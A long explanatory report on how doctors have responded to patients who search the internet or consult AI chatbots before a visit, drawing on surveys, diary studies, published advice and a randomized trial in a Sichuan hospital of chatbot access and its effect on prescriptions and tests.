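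Only 18% of the German doctors considered telling patients not to search promising and practicable, compared with 66% for suggesting reputable sites and 55% for going through the patient's findings together. But only 46% said they recommended sites at least occasionally, and 39% said they generally asked certain groups of patients whether they had searched.

### Did searching make people anxious?

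Doctors feared that searching would frighten patients and mislead them about what was wrong, and some governments ran "Don't Google It" campaigns.

The fear that searching makes patients anxious relates to cyberchondria, which is repeated searching about health that is driven by anxiety and makes it worse. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, combined seven studies of 3,069 people and found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety, the fear of having or getting a serious illness. The association is strong partly because the usual questionnaire for cyberchondria asks how distressed people feel when they search. The correlation also doesn't show whether searching makes people anxious or anxious people search more.

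Searching could cause anxiety through escalation, in which someone starts with a headache and ends up reading about brain tumours. White and Horvitz, whose work Schenkel and colleagues describe, examined the everyday search logs of 515 people and found that about 2% of all queries were medical and only about 5% of those escalated. In a laboratory experiment by Singh and Brown, around 60% of participants escalated at least once. Escalated searches left people more anxious than other searches did, whether or not they had been anxious about their health beforehand.

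Many people also find searching reassuring. White and Horvitz also surveyed Microsoft employees. According to the systematic review *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, 38.5% had at some time felt more anxious because of online health information, while 50.3% said looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. *The effect of Dr Google on doctor–patient encounters in primary care* (Van Riel, Auwerx and colleagues, 2017) analysed responses from 718 Flemish internet users. About 40% were usually or always reassured after a search, and 30% were usually or always more worried.

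Doctors are likely to see more patients who were worried by searching than patients who were calmed by it, because those who were calmed may never make an appointment. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal* makes this point about a survey in a gastroenterology clinic, where 21% of the patients who had searched said it had raised their anxiety and only 2% said it had lowered it. Consistent with this, Van Riel and colleagues found that people who visited their GP often were more likely to say that searching increased their worries. Doctors who see many anxious searchers could therefore wrongly conclude that searching usually makes people anxious.

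Following the same people over time gives better evidence on cause. In *Relationship Between Adolescent Health Anxiety and Health-Related Internet Use*, Svestkova, Smahel and Dedkova (2025) surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents up to three times, six months apart, and compared each one with their own usual level. Among those who began with medium health anxiety, using the internet for health more than usual predicted more anxiety than usual six months later, with standardised effects of 0.16 and 0.18 over the two intervals. Those who began with low anxiety showed a similar effect in the first interval. Among the most anxious adolescents, changes in health-related internet use did not predict later anxiety. Svestkova and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the same pattern in adults.

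This is nearly the opposite of what doctors worried about. A change in searching may affect anxiety least in the very anxious patients who stood out to German doctors, perhaps because their searching and anxiety are already so high. However, the study ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a new symptom or an illness in the family could have increased both searching and worry.

### Did searching help people find the right diagnosis?

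In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) gave 5,000 US adults a short description of an illness and asked them to imagine that a close relative had it. Participants named up to three possible diagnoses and chose how urgently to seek care. They then searched the internet for an average of 12 minutes and answered again.

After people searched the internet, the share who named the right diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. The share who got the urgency right hardly changed (74.5% before, 74.1% after), and average anxiety did not change. Most people (85%) kept their original diagnosis. Of the 746 who changed it, 478 went from wrong to right and 268 (36%) from right to wrong. The study had no comparison group that thought again for 12 minutes without searching, so some of the small gain might have come from the extra thinking.

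For *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) recruited 300 people waiting in two Baltimore emergency departments with new but not severe symptoms. They randomly assigned a third to search on Google with its special health features, a third to search with those features turned off, and a third not to search. The patients then listed three likely diagnoses, and the researchers counted how many patients matched at least two of the clinician's three. The shares were 27.0%, 28.3% and 23.8% respectively, differences small enough to be due to chance.

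Searching did not measurably affect satisfaction with the visit either, and Martin and colleagues concluded that it left anxiety unchanged. However, a later review, *eHealth literacy in emergency care*, reports that the trial showed lower anxiety in patients who did not search or who had Google's health features. Anxiety did fall significantly in those two groups and not in the third, but these tests compared each group with its own starting level, not with the other groups. The median change was zero in all three. The second measurement also came after the visit, so the clinician could already have reassured everyone.

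The trial was a weak test of ordinary searching because patients searched for about four minutes, and nearly half had already looked up their symptoms before they arrived. Three of the researchers worked at Google, though the result was hardly favorable to its product.

About 250 of the trial's 300 patients had looked up their symptoms, counting those in the third group who had searched at home, but only 13 mentioned anything they had found online. The clinicians thought the information from those 13 had helped them and their patients make decisions together. The same clinicians had given a median answer of 16.5 out of 100 when asked whether they liked patients to bring in search results.

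### Did it help to discuss the findings?

Tan and Goonawardene (2017), in *Internet Health Information Seeking and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, reviewed 18 studies from the patient's perspective. Estimates of how many searchers told their doctor ranged from 25% in an Italian survey to 72.5% at a Saudi outpatient clinic. The most common reason for not telling was fear of how the doctor would react. Some patients asked questions based on their reading without saying so, and others silently checked the doctor's advice against it.

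Most patients who discussed their findings were glad they had. At the Saudi clinic, 72% of them thought it had helped their relationship with the doctor. Only two of the 18 studies looked at satisfaction. In one, an American study of 120 rheumatology patients, both patients and doctors were more satisfied with appointments in which they discussed the patient's internet information, even if the patient didn't say it came from the internet. In the other, an Israeli study, patients who shared their findings felt they had received more attention than those who didn't.

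But patients chose whether to mention their searches, and many first watched the doctor to gauge the likely reaction. Those who expected a good reaction would have been more likely both to raise the subject and to leave satisfied, whatever the discussion achieved. Interviews with psychiatric patients in Vienna suggest this effect could be strong. Patients who already had a good relationship with their doctor mostly judged the doctor's reaction positive, even when it was evasive or openly critical.

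A doctor's bad reaction does seem to matter to patients. In a telephone survey of the American public that Murray and colleagues ran alongside their survey of doctors, 49% of patients who thought their doctor felt threatened were seriously dissatisfied with the visit. These are again patients' impressions, but they are consistent with what the doctors said about feeling challenged. None of the 18 studies tested whether a participative response led patients to drop false beliefs or make better decisions. In terms of the simple model, the studies provide evidence about reach, but not about the catch rate or the false overruling rate.

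### From a list of links to a single answer

Doctors and patients will probably behave much the same way with chatbots as they did with internet searches. Doctors still have little time, and the Polish survey of AI users found that patients still fear the doctor's reaction. If a doctor scoffs at chatbots, patients may stop mentioning them, just as the Toronto doctor's patients learned not to bring printouts.

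The information itself has changed more. A search engine returned a list of links, and patients had to work out which ones applied to them. In the Baltimore trial, Google's health features responded to "chest pain" but not to "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks". A chatbot accepts the longer description, along with the patient's age, medicines and test results, and writes one answer that appears to be about that patient.

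Chatbot answers could make visits easier, because they should seem relevant more often than printouts did, and a patient can bring a paragraph instead of 60 sheets. In the 2001 survey, 44% of doctors who thought the information was relevant to the patient said the relationship had improved, compared with 11% of those who thought it wasn't.

It could also make them harder. An answer that names the likely cause of a patient's vertigo competes with the doctor's opinion more directly than a general article about vertigo does. The Toronto doctors objected most to patients who arrived with a diagnosis, and a chatbot will give one to anyone who asks. Patients may also hold on to a chatbot's diagnosis more firmly than one they found through a search. Most of Levine and Mehrotra's participants kept their first guess after reading search results, which suggests that a list of links did little to change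 minds, for better or worse, though a single fluent answer may do more.

With chatbots, doctors also cannot rely on the remedy they most often asked for, which was websites to recommend to patients. A doctor could read a website once and recommend it to every patient with the same condition, knowing roughly what they would find there. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the answer depends on what the patient types, so a doctor who recommends one cannot know beforehand what it will tell the patient.

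## How do clinicians now respond to patients who have asked a chatbot?

Most doctors say they don't mind patients asking chatbots about their health, and most say they discuss the answers patients bring them. Patients recall less discussion than doctors report. Doctors can find plenty of advice on how to hold these conversations, but it is based mainly on experience and opinion.

### What doctors want patients to ask

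The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,180 who answered questions about patients' use of AI, 70% thought patients' use of general-purpose chatbots for health information or decisions was positive or had no impact. Their views depended a lot on the task.

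| Task | Would sometimes or definitely want patients to use AI | Would rarely or never want it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines and side effects | 68% | 17% |
| General health questions | 64% | 15% |
| Personal questions about their own health | 55% | 24% |
| Reviewing the note from their last visit | 50% | 22% |
| Interpreting lab results | 43% | 37% |
| Interpreting new symptoms before a visit | 40% | 35% |
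| Second opinions on diagnosis or treatment | 37% | 40% |
| Interpreting radiology reports and images | 31% | 46% |
| Interpreting pathology results | 31% | 49% |

*The remaining physicians had no strong feelings.*

Nearly half of physicians would "never" or "rarely" want patients to use AI on radiology or pathology results, and only about a quarter chose "never". The association's own summary incorrectly reports the whole group as "never".

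Doctors are divided over some common uses of chatbots, such as asking about symptoms or lab results. Some patients ask about lab results because no one has gone over the results with them yet, so doctors who dislike this might achieve more by explaining results promptly than by discouraging chatbot use.

Questions about medicines may also be riskier than the doctors' approval suggests. Asking about side effects can lead someone to stop a drug, as happened with the kidney patient. Some patients of Jason Goldman, a Florida internist, have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping lifesaving cholesterol medication, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*.

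### What doctors say they do

*Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* (Almalki and AlMubarak, 2026) surveyed 393 physicians in Saudi Arabia. In the previous six months, 262 of them had seen a patient who had used AI for health information. Of those 262, 76% said they discussed the information with the patient and 55% said they took it into account, although only 20% of the full sample agreed that health information from AI was reliable. The researchers recruited through social media and asked physicians to pass the link on, so the sample may not be typical.

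Physicians aged 50 or over had the least favourable views of patients' AI use. Only 19 of 66 (29%) said that in the past six months they had seen a patient who had used AI, compared with 106 of the 132 physicians in their thirties (80%). Older physicians may have older patients, who use AI less. But they may also ask about it less, or their patients may expect disapproval and not mention it.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference tools, surveyed clinicians and patients for *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors*. Among doctors and nurses, 56% said they review what the patient brings and explain how it compares with evidence-based resources, and another 31% said they review it and use it in the discussion. So 87% of clinicians reported engaging with the material, but only 59% of patients said their clinician had welcomed and engaged with it.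 Another 20% said the clinician had listened without fully engaging, and 19% said the clinician had acknowledged the information without discussing it.

The company's summary gives no sample sizes, the most popular answer mentions the kind of product it sells, and the clinicians and patients weren't describing the same visits. Still, the gap is unsurprising, because people tend to describe their own conduct generously, and what a busy doctor considers a review may feel dismissive to the patient. Wolters Kluwer's *How patients feel about using AI in healthcare* adds that 67% of urban patients found that the information they brought was welcome, compared with 47% of rural patients, who were also less likely to bring any.

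*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reported similar results from 524 American adults. Asked how their doctor had reacted when they discussed AI information, 58% chose a collaborative response, 24% a neutral one, and 8% a dismissive or defensive one. But the question was worded as if everyone had had such a discussion, and all 524 people answered it. Only about a third of American adults ask AI about their health, so some respondents were probably describing a discussion that never happened.

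Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, surveyed 211 US providers in February 2026. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report*, 38% said patients regularly bring in summaries from ChatGPT, and 37% said patients had made serious health decisions based on ChatGPT before consulting a provider. A provider could say yes to the second question because of a single patient, so the 37% figure doesn't measure how often this happens. While 64% said patients' use of ChatGPT increases the risk of misinformation, 60% said it helps explain medical terms. Only 32% thought patients should use ChatGPT solely under a physician's guidance, though most patients don't use it that way.

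Some doctors resent being compared with a chatbot. When Goldman makes a recommendation and patients say they will ask AI, he wonders, "Then why are you here?" Korean psychiatrists in *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* described patients who checked their advice against a chatbot or requested medicines that a chatbot had recommended. Agreement between the chatbot and the psychiatrist sometimes strengthened the patient's trust, but some patients became less willing to accept the diagnosis or follow the treatment when the two disagreed.

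Doctors and patients may also judge the same answer by different standards. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for type 2 diabetes, concludes that patients compare the advice with having no information, while physicians compare it with adequate clinical care. A patient could therefore be pleased with an answer that worries her doctor because it leaves out an important warning. However, the patients and physicians in the study rated different answers, which may explain some of the difference.

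### How doctors are advised to respond

Researchers at two University of California campuses wrote an article about responding to patients who have consulted a chatbot in *The Laryngoscope*, a journal for ear, nose and throat doctors. TechTarget's *How docs can manage patients consulting AI medical advice* summarises their approach as "empathy first, knowledge second". Individual doctors elsewhere recommend much the same order.

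1. Ask whether the patient has used AI. Emily Kirkpatrick, a doctor interviewed for InSight+'s *When your patient arrives with an AI self-diagnosis* (2026), an Australian guide for GPs, can remember only one patient who volunteered it, but finds that people are open about it when she asks. Douglas Spotts, a board member of the American Academy of Family Physicians, mixes the question in with others about websites and influencers so that it sounds routine, according to TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* The evidence for this step is the two doctors' own experience.

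2. Find out what the patient typed and what worried them. David Fraile-Navarro, a GP by training who researches generative AI, suggests reading the conversation together, which can show where it went off track. Robert Shpiner of the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the example of someone who asks about headaches because a parent died young and they fear brain cancer. In Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026), he recommends treating the search as part of the patient's history. This is also expert opinion.

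3. Check the answer against the history, the examination and local guidelines. Kirkpatrick warns Australian GPs that many chatbots learned mostly from American data. Doctors check information this way all the time, but how well they do it with chatbot advice is a separate question, and the guide offers no evidence on it.

4. Say what is right in the answer as well as what is wrong. Shpiner would tell a patient plainly that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was right about one thing or wrong about another. If the chatbot raised something he hadn't considered, he would say so and look into it. He expects this to build trust, but he is offering a judgment, not a test result.

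5. Decide together what to do. The *Laryngoscope* researchers recommend explaining the chatbot's information, then setting out the options that are actually available, with their advantages and drawbacks. They based their advice on a literature review that covered how well different ways of talking to patients work. That gives it more support than one doctor's experience, but it is not a trial of the whole approach with patients who have used chatbots.

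*Where Evidence‐Based Medicine Meets AI* offers similar advice, again as opinion. None of this has the force of a regulator's rule.

Much of the advice seems designed for a patient who is wrong. Both the *Laryngoscope* article and the Australian guide tell doctors to explain what chatbots can't do, such as examine the patient. These limits apply even when the chatbot is correct, so explaining them doesn't help the patient judge a particular answer. A doctor who stops there could talk someone out of good advice. Shpiner's fourth step is the best protection against that, because the doctor has to say which parts of the answer are correct.

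Doctors want more help with AI. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% had received no training in AI from any source, and 92% wanted more. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, an older survey of 1,006 British GPs, 80% at least somewhat agreed that they needed more support or training. Both questions were about AI in general, so they don't show how many doctors want to practise talking with patients who have asked a chatbot.

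### Where doctors enter and leave the process

The recommended conversation takes place in one appointment, but patients may use a chatbot for weeks before and after it. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients in China, with conditions ranging from migraine to breast cancer, to keep a diary for four weeks. Of the 587 entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only a language model, 80 involved both a model and a clinician, and 29 involved only a clinician. Fewer than one in five of these entries involved a clinician, and nearly three quarters of those also involved a model.

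These proportions probably overstate normal use. Cao and colleagues recruited people who already used language models, introduced them to more, and paid them $1.50 for each entry that recorded a consultation but nothing for days without one. The patients were also young (average age 25), and 21 of the 25 were women. The diaries are more useful for showing the timing of events.

Patients often saw a doctor after a chatbot had said that something might be serious. One woman with an inflamed ear went to hospital after two chatbots told her to have it examined. Eighteen of the 25 said a chatbot had helped them describe their symptoms accurately. The woman with the ear problem had learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from AI and suggested that diagnosis to her doctor. He asked her about a popping sound, examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis. Such preparation could make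 a short appointment more productive, but a patient who has read a list of typical symptoms may also be more inclined to report them.

After their appointments, patients mostly stopped mentioning doctors in their diaries. A patient with kidney stones said that doctors gave her a general direction and the chatbot turned it into daily actions. Another asked a chatbot every day about her recovery from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, including which symptoms needed medical attention. She had check-ups on days 17 and 18 of the study. A third, who had an ovarian cyst, decided that her symptoms were normal based on a chatbot's rule about how long they should last.

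Patients also used chatbots to reconsider what a doctor had told them. One patient's doctor advised a course of light and ozone therapy. She read in a chatbot's reply that one round was enough and more could cause damage, so she decided to stop after one. When she raised this at a follow-up, her doctor accepted the plan. Another patient's doctor wanted to schedule surgery that day, but she put it off to discuss it with a chatbot and her family. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, by contrast, patients said they would always follow the doctor if the two disagreed, though people may not be able to predict what they would do.

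Cao and colleagues deliberately made no corrections during the study, and they analysed the patients' experiences, not the accuracy of the advice, so it is unclear whether the patient who delayed surgery was sensible, lucky or neither. But the diaries suggest that asking about chatbots only once, at the start of a visit, misses much of patients' use of them. Before patients leave, a doctor could also tell them which symptoms they should return for, since they may otherwise ask a chatbot.

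Patients who use AI to check a doctor's advice afterwards may still trust the doctor. In Ding and Wang's survey of 546 Chinese AI users, people who said AI helped them confirm or understand a diagnosis tended to trust physicians slightly more. A one-point higher score for understanding, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.20 points more trust. But respondents reported all of this themselves at one point in time, and those who already trusted their doctors may have given higher ratings to everything.

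### Does asking about AI waste time or save it?

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that he can spend the first 10 minutes of a 15-minute appointment "talking the patient down from what GPT told them to do." Of the Saudi physicians who had seen patients bring information from AI, 79% agreed that they spent more time on these visits, and 66% said the information made decisions harder. Asking physicians whether they agreed that visits took longer may have encouraged agreement, and nobody timed the visits.

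Other doctors think these discussions can save time or resources. One of the Korean psychiatrists thought it was an efficient use of a short appointment when a patient summarised their conversations with AI and asked for an opinion on them. Shpiner argues that spending an extra 10 minutes on why someone fears a brain tumour can spare the patient a visit to a neurologist and a CT scan.

Both sides could be right, because they are counting different things. The doctor spends the 10 minutes today, while the patient and the health system save the cost of the scan later. A doctor with another patient waiting gets little of that benefit. Not asking saves time during the visit, but Wachter's patient would still have believed the chatbot if Wachter had never found out about its advice.

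Shpiner has suggested doing some of this work outside the appointment. A practice would offer its own AI platform, and staff would review patients' questions within a day or so, much as an emergency department nurse reviews the previous day's discharges. Staff could then see much more of the advice patients receive, because patients wouldn't have to mention it. This is only an idea, and it would require staff time, patients willing to use the practice's chatbot instead of their usual one, and someone to watch for emergencies reported overnight.

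### Could a doctor be liable for recommending a chatbot?

*Discussing the concerns raised by the use of ChatGPT in ENT emergencies*, a letter about ear, nose and throat care, raises the question of who is responsible if doctors treat ChatGPT as reliable for certain conditions and a patient unknowingly uses it for one where it isn't safe. According to the letter, ChatGPT's varying answers make this problem harder.

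Doctors worry about blame when AI makes mistakes. Those surveyed by the American Medical Association ranked clear liability frameworks first among seven regulatory changes that would make them trust and adopt AI tools. But the question was about tools that doctors use in their own practices, so the result doesn't show that recommending a public chatbot has got anyone into legal trouble.

The argument for recommending chatbots anyway is that patients will use them whatever the doctor says, so it is safer to tell them what the tools are good for. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post for family doctors, lists low-stakes uses, including translating jargon, summarising test results, preparing questions for a visit and brainstorming possible causes of symptoms. It also describes a study that found significant limitations in how ChatGPT Health,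 OpenAI's health service, judged how urgently people needed care.

A doctor could follow this by recommending a chatbot for preparing questions and warning patients not to use it to decide whether they need to go to hospital. That seems more defensible than a general endorsement, though the law differs from place to place. The boundary is also hard for patients to keep to, because someone who asks a chatbot what might be causing their chest pain will probably want to know next how urgent it is.

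A doctor who discusses a chatbot answer that a patient has brought in is giving ordinary medical advice, and presumably has the usual responsibility for it. This is different from recommending the chatbot.

### Can better conversations make up for poor access to care?

Shpiner mainly argues, in a July 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, that people turn to chatbots because chatbots are available, not because they are wise. *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (GMJ News, 2026) says he sees heavy chatbot use more as a sign of failures in access to care than as a preference for the technology. If he is right, teaching doctors to respond kindly won't help people who can't get an appointment.

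Wachter largely agrees. "If the system worked, the need for these tools would be far less," he said in Khaleej Times' *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*. The article describes Americans waiting months for specialists and paying hundreds of dollars a visit. KFF's poll gives Wachter's view some support, because some users had turned to AI when they couldn't afford or find a provider.

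But most users did not give those reasons. Health Tech World's *Third of US adults use AI for health information, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of users in the same poll wanted quick information or support, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Richer Americans also use chatbots for health more than poorer Americans, so lack of access cannot fully explain this use.

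How much it explains depends on what counts as access. Someone who wants a quick answer could be asking about a rash at 11 at night, when no health system is likely to offer an in-person visit. They could also be trying to avoid a three-week wait, which is an access problem even if they never describe it as one. Several of the Chinese patients saw doctors seven or more times in four weeks and still asked chatbots what the doctors had meant, because the appointments were so short. For them, better access would have meant longer conversations with the doctor.

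Shpiner recommends being open about AI in the exam room. He also wants practices to make it easier to reach a person by phone and to sort urgent problems from minor ones. Patients who know that the practice will see them promptly if a leg swells have less need to ask a chatbot whether to worry.

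## What changes in a medical visit when the patient has asked a chatbot first?

Chen and colleagues randomly chose which patients at a hospital in Sichuan, in south-west China, got access to a chatbot before their appointment. Their experiment can therefore show how access affected visits, which the surveys and diaries described so far can't, because they mostly cover people who chose to ask a chatbot. Patients with access received fewer prescriptions and had more tests. The difference was larger when their doctor valued what patients learn elsewhere.

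### How the experiment worked

The hospital is large and public, with about 900 outpatient visits a day. Its patients are mostly rural, and 44% of those in the experiment were farmers, so probably few had used AI much before. Patients book directly with specialists, without a family doctor to advise them first, and the average visit lasts about nine minutes.

Chen and colleagues first randomly assigned 179 doctors to an exposed group of 117 and an unexposed group of 62. Then, from 2 June to 3 July 2025, they sent a chatbot link to a randomly chosen half of the patients who booked online with exposed doctors, and to none of the unexposed doctors' patients.

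Each exposed doctor treated both patients who were offered the chatbot and patients who weren't, so comparing these two groups shows the effect of the offer. Comparing the exposed doctors' patients who weren't offered the chatbot with the unexposed doctors' patients tests whether meeting chatbot users changed how doctors treated everyone, since neither group had the chatbot.

The exposed doctors completed 11,666 visits, 5,828 of them with patients who had the link. These patients got the link as soon as they booked, on average about a day before the visit, with a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it. They used it before 998 of the 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men and people in formal employment were the most likely to use it.

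Chen (2025) registered the plan for *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* before the experiment began. The registration lists prescriptions, the use of tests and visit length among the primary outcomes, so the main results concern outcomes the researchers had said they would examine. It also describes a shorter, two-week trial with 210 doctors. The finished paper gives no estimate of the effect on visit length, an unfortunate omission because many doctors complain that chatbot users take up more of their time.

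### What the chatbot told patients

Chen and colleagues call the chatbot's advice directional, meaning that it leans towards some decisions and away from others. They analysed 1,192 patient messages from 956 visits, along with the chatbot's replies. Most conversations were a single question and answer, and two thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked what was wrong. Patients brought up medicines in 11% of messages and tests in 9%, while the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies.

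| Topic | Replies that recommended it without caution | Replies that included a caution |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| Medicines in general | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Antibiotics | 7.8% | 87.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 3.8% | 90.8% |

*Shares of the replies that mentioned each topic. "Medicines in general" excludes the two categories below it.*

Other chatbots also recommend tests more readily than medicines. The researchers gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models mentioned tests, each recommended them without caution at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the figure ranged from 10% to 56%.

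Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to legal liability. A developer could be sued over a drug its chatbot recommended, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. They note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective. But this explanation infers a motive, and the researchers acknowledge that the same caution protects patients whom nobody has examined yet. A careful doctor answering strangers by text message might be just as cautious. Caution varies widely across models, which suggests that developers' choices affect it but doesn't show why they made those choices.

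The percentages also depend on how the researchers sorted the replies. They counted a list of tests and their purposes as a recommendation, but not advice to ask a doctor whether to take a drug. Some of the cautions were about self-medication, which is no reason to refuse a doctor's prescription, though patients may still have come away wary of medicines.

### Fewer prescriptions and more tests

| Outcome of the visit | Average rate | Effect of offering the chatbot |
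|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points |

These effects are intention-to-treat averages, so they include the five in six patients who ignored the link. Both main changes were in the direction the chatbot tended to advise.

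Total spending did not measurably change. At list prices, patients with the link spent about 7 yuan less on medicines and 6 yuan more on tests, out of roughly 206 yuan a visit. The estimate for total spending is rough and is compatible with a change of about 7% in either direction.

The hospital's records don't show whether patients needed the missing prescriptions. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the reduction was probably good for patients. The reduction was also largest among doctors who had been prescribing the most. Prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine fell by 2.8 points among doctors who had prescribed it more than was typical for their department, and by only 0.5 points among the others. This pattern would fit a chatbot that mainly cut excess, but heavy prescribers also have more prescriptions to cut, necessary or not, and no doctor reviewed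 the cases to judge them. The trial therefore shows that patients' access to a chatbot changed their care, but not whether their reliance on it was appropriate.

The evidence that return visits fell is much weaker than the evidence for the other results. The fall is marginally significant at best, and not even marginally significant when the researchers allow for similarities between visits to the same doctor or count only each patient's first visit during the experiment. A patient who did not come back might have recovered, but might also have given up or gone to another hospital.

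### From the offer to actual use

Among patients who used the chatbot, the 4.6-point effect of the offer corresponds to an effect of about 27 points, and the 2.7-point increase in testing to about 16. These estimates divide each effect by take-up, as before, and assume that the link had no effect on patients who ignored it.

If users would otherwise have received prescriptions about as often as everyone else, a single question and answer with the chatbot cut their prescription rate from nearly 90% to just over 60%, a large effect for such a short exchange.

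The figures for traditional Chinese medicine are another reason for doubt. Among users, the estimated fall in prescriptions is 13 points, but the chatbot mentioned traditional medicine in only 11% of its replies, and so in at most 14% of conversations. For these mentions alone to explain the fall, nearly everyone who read one would have had to go without a prescription they would otherwise have received. The true effect may well be smaller, since the margin of error runs from about 5 to 21 points. Or warnings about medicines in general may have put patients off traditional ones too.

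The offer may also have affected people who never opened the chatbot. According to the registry entry, patients with the link were also prompted to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit. Some may have asked a different AI or thought harder about what they wanted from the doctor. In that case, the 27 points overstate the effect of using the chatbot, but the 4.6 points would still measure the effect of the whole offer, including the messages.

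### Doctors who welcomed patients' knowledge

Patients in this trial could not act on most of the advice without a doctor to write the prescription or order the test, so it matters which doctors changed what they did. Chen and colleagues surveyed the doctors after the experiment and classed them as open if they rated medical knowledge that patients had picked up elsewhere as "very helpful", and as stressing authority if they strongly agreed that patients should closely follow doctors' recommendations.

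| Doctors | Effect of the offer on prescriptions | Effect of the offer on tests |
|---|---|---|
| Open to patients' knowledge | −10.4 points | +9.4 points |
| Less open | −3.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Stressed authority | −3.2 points | +1.5 points |
| Did not stress authority | −6.8 points | +4.6 points |

*Calculated from the published estimates. The top two rows and the bottom two rows are different ways of dividing the same doctors.*

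The offer reduced prescriptions about three times as much among open doctors as among the rest. It raised testing by more than 9 points among open doctors and hardly at all among the others. The effects were weaker among doctors who stressed authority, although the difference in testing between them and their colleagues could be due to chance.

Doctors who were less open still prescribed less to patients with the link. The average effects imply that open doctors handled about a fifth of the visits. If so, more than half of the fall in prescriptions came from visits to less open doctors, and most of the extra tests came from visits to open ones.

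The natural interpretation is that how much a chatbot's advice changes care depends largely on how open the doctor is to it. A patient who mentions a worry about antibiotics will have more influence on a doctor who wants to hear it. But this openness would make doctors more responsive to the advice without making them better at judging it. If the chatbot's warning about antibiotics was right but its strong emphasis on tests was wrong, open doctors would have acted on both.

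Doctors' openness was not randomly assigned, so something else about them could explain the difference. Psychiatrists and surgeons each made up about a quarter of the doctors, and open doctors may have been more common in departments where there was more room to change. Doctors also gave their opinions after the experiment, when a month of well-prepared patients might have made some of them more open. That influence was probably small, though, because there were fewer than nine chatbot users per exposed doctor. The public registry entry does not mention dividing doctors by openness, so this comparison may have been added later.

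The differences are also suspiciously large. If 17% of open doctors' patients used the chatbot, as in the trial as a whole, the effects of the offer imply that using it lowered the chance of a prescription by about 61 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by about 55. Perhaps more of these patients used it, or random variation exaggerated the gap between the two kinds of doctor. The direction of the finding is believable and fits what doctors have long reported about their own behavior, but the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere.

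### What patients may have said to the doctor

Nobody recorded these visits, so any account of what happened between the chatbot's advice and the doctor's decision is inference. Patients may have asked for tests that the chatbot had suggested. They may have described their symptoms well enough for the doctor to see a reason for a test. Or doctors may have ordered tests to protect themselves against complaints from patients who seemed less willing to take their word.

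Chen and colleagues say their trial cannot show whether doctors ordered tests defensively or because patients asked for them. They think requests are the better explanation, because testing rose among doctors who were open to patients' knowledge and not among those who stressed authority, who would presumably be quicker to feel challenged. This is reasonable but not decisive, since a doctor can find patients' knowledge very helpful and still order a scan as a precaution.

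An older experiment controlled exactly what the patient said. In *Patient knowledge and antibiotic abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2011) sent pairs of people pretending to be ill to the same doctors in China with identical flu-like complaints. One person in each pair asked a question that showed an understanding of when antibiotics are appropriate, and the other only described the symptoms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics less often to the informed patient, whose medicines also cost less. Doctors also told that patient more about side effects, but the interaction between doctor and patient was worse.

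One well-informed question can change a prescription, which makes the Sichuan result easier to believe. The change was more clearly for the better with the simulated patients, because they were not ill and did not need the drugs. The Sichuan patients had real complaints, and some may have missed out on useful care.

Currie and colleagues concluded that antibiotic overuse in China is caused mainly by health care providers and not by patients' demands. The Sichuan conversations are consistent with this, since patients mentioned antibiotics in only 0.1% of their messages. It therefore seems more likely that some patients questioned a drug the doctor was about to prescribe anyway than that the chatbot worked mainly by talking people out of asking for antibiotics.

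Doctors can have financial reasons to prescribe. *Addressing antibiotic abuse in China* (Currie, Lin and Meng, 2014), another audit study, examined what happens when those incentives are removed. Chen and colleagues report that doctors' salaries and bonuses in Sichuan did not depend on drug sales. Doctors there had less money to lose by agreeing with a sceptical patient, so a chatbot might have less influence where doctors profit from what they prescribe.

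### Did doctors treat their other patients differently?

Doctors did not carry the change over to patients without the chatbot. Among patients who had no link, those who saw exposed doctors received about as many prescriptions and tests as those who saw unexposed doctors. The differences between the two groups of doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Whatever made doctors prescribe less to chatbot users seems to have been limited to those visits.

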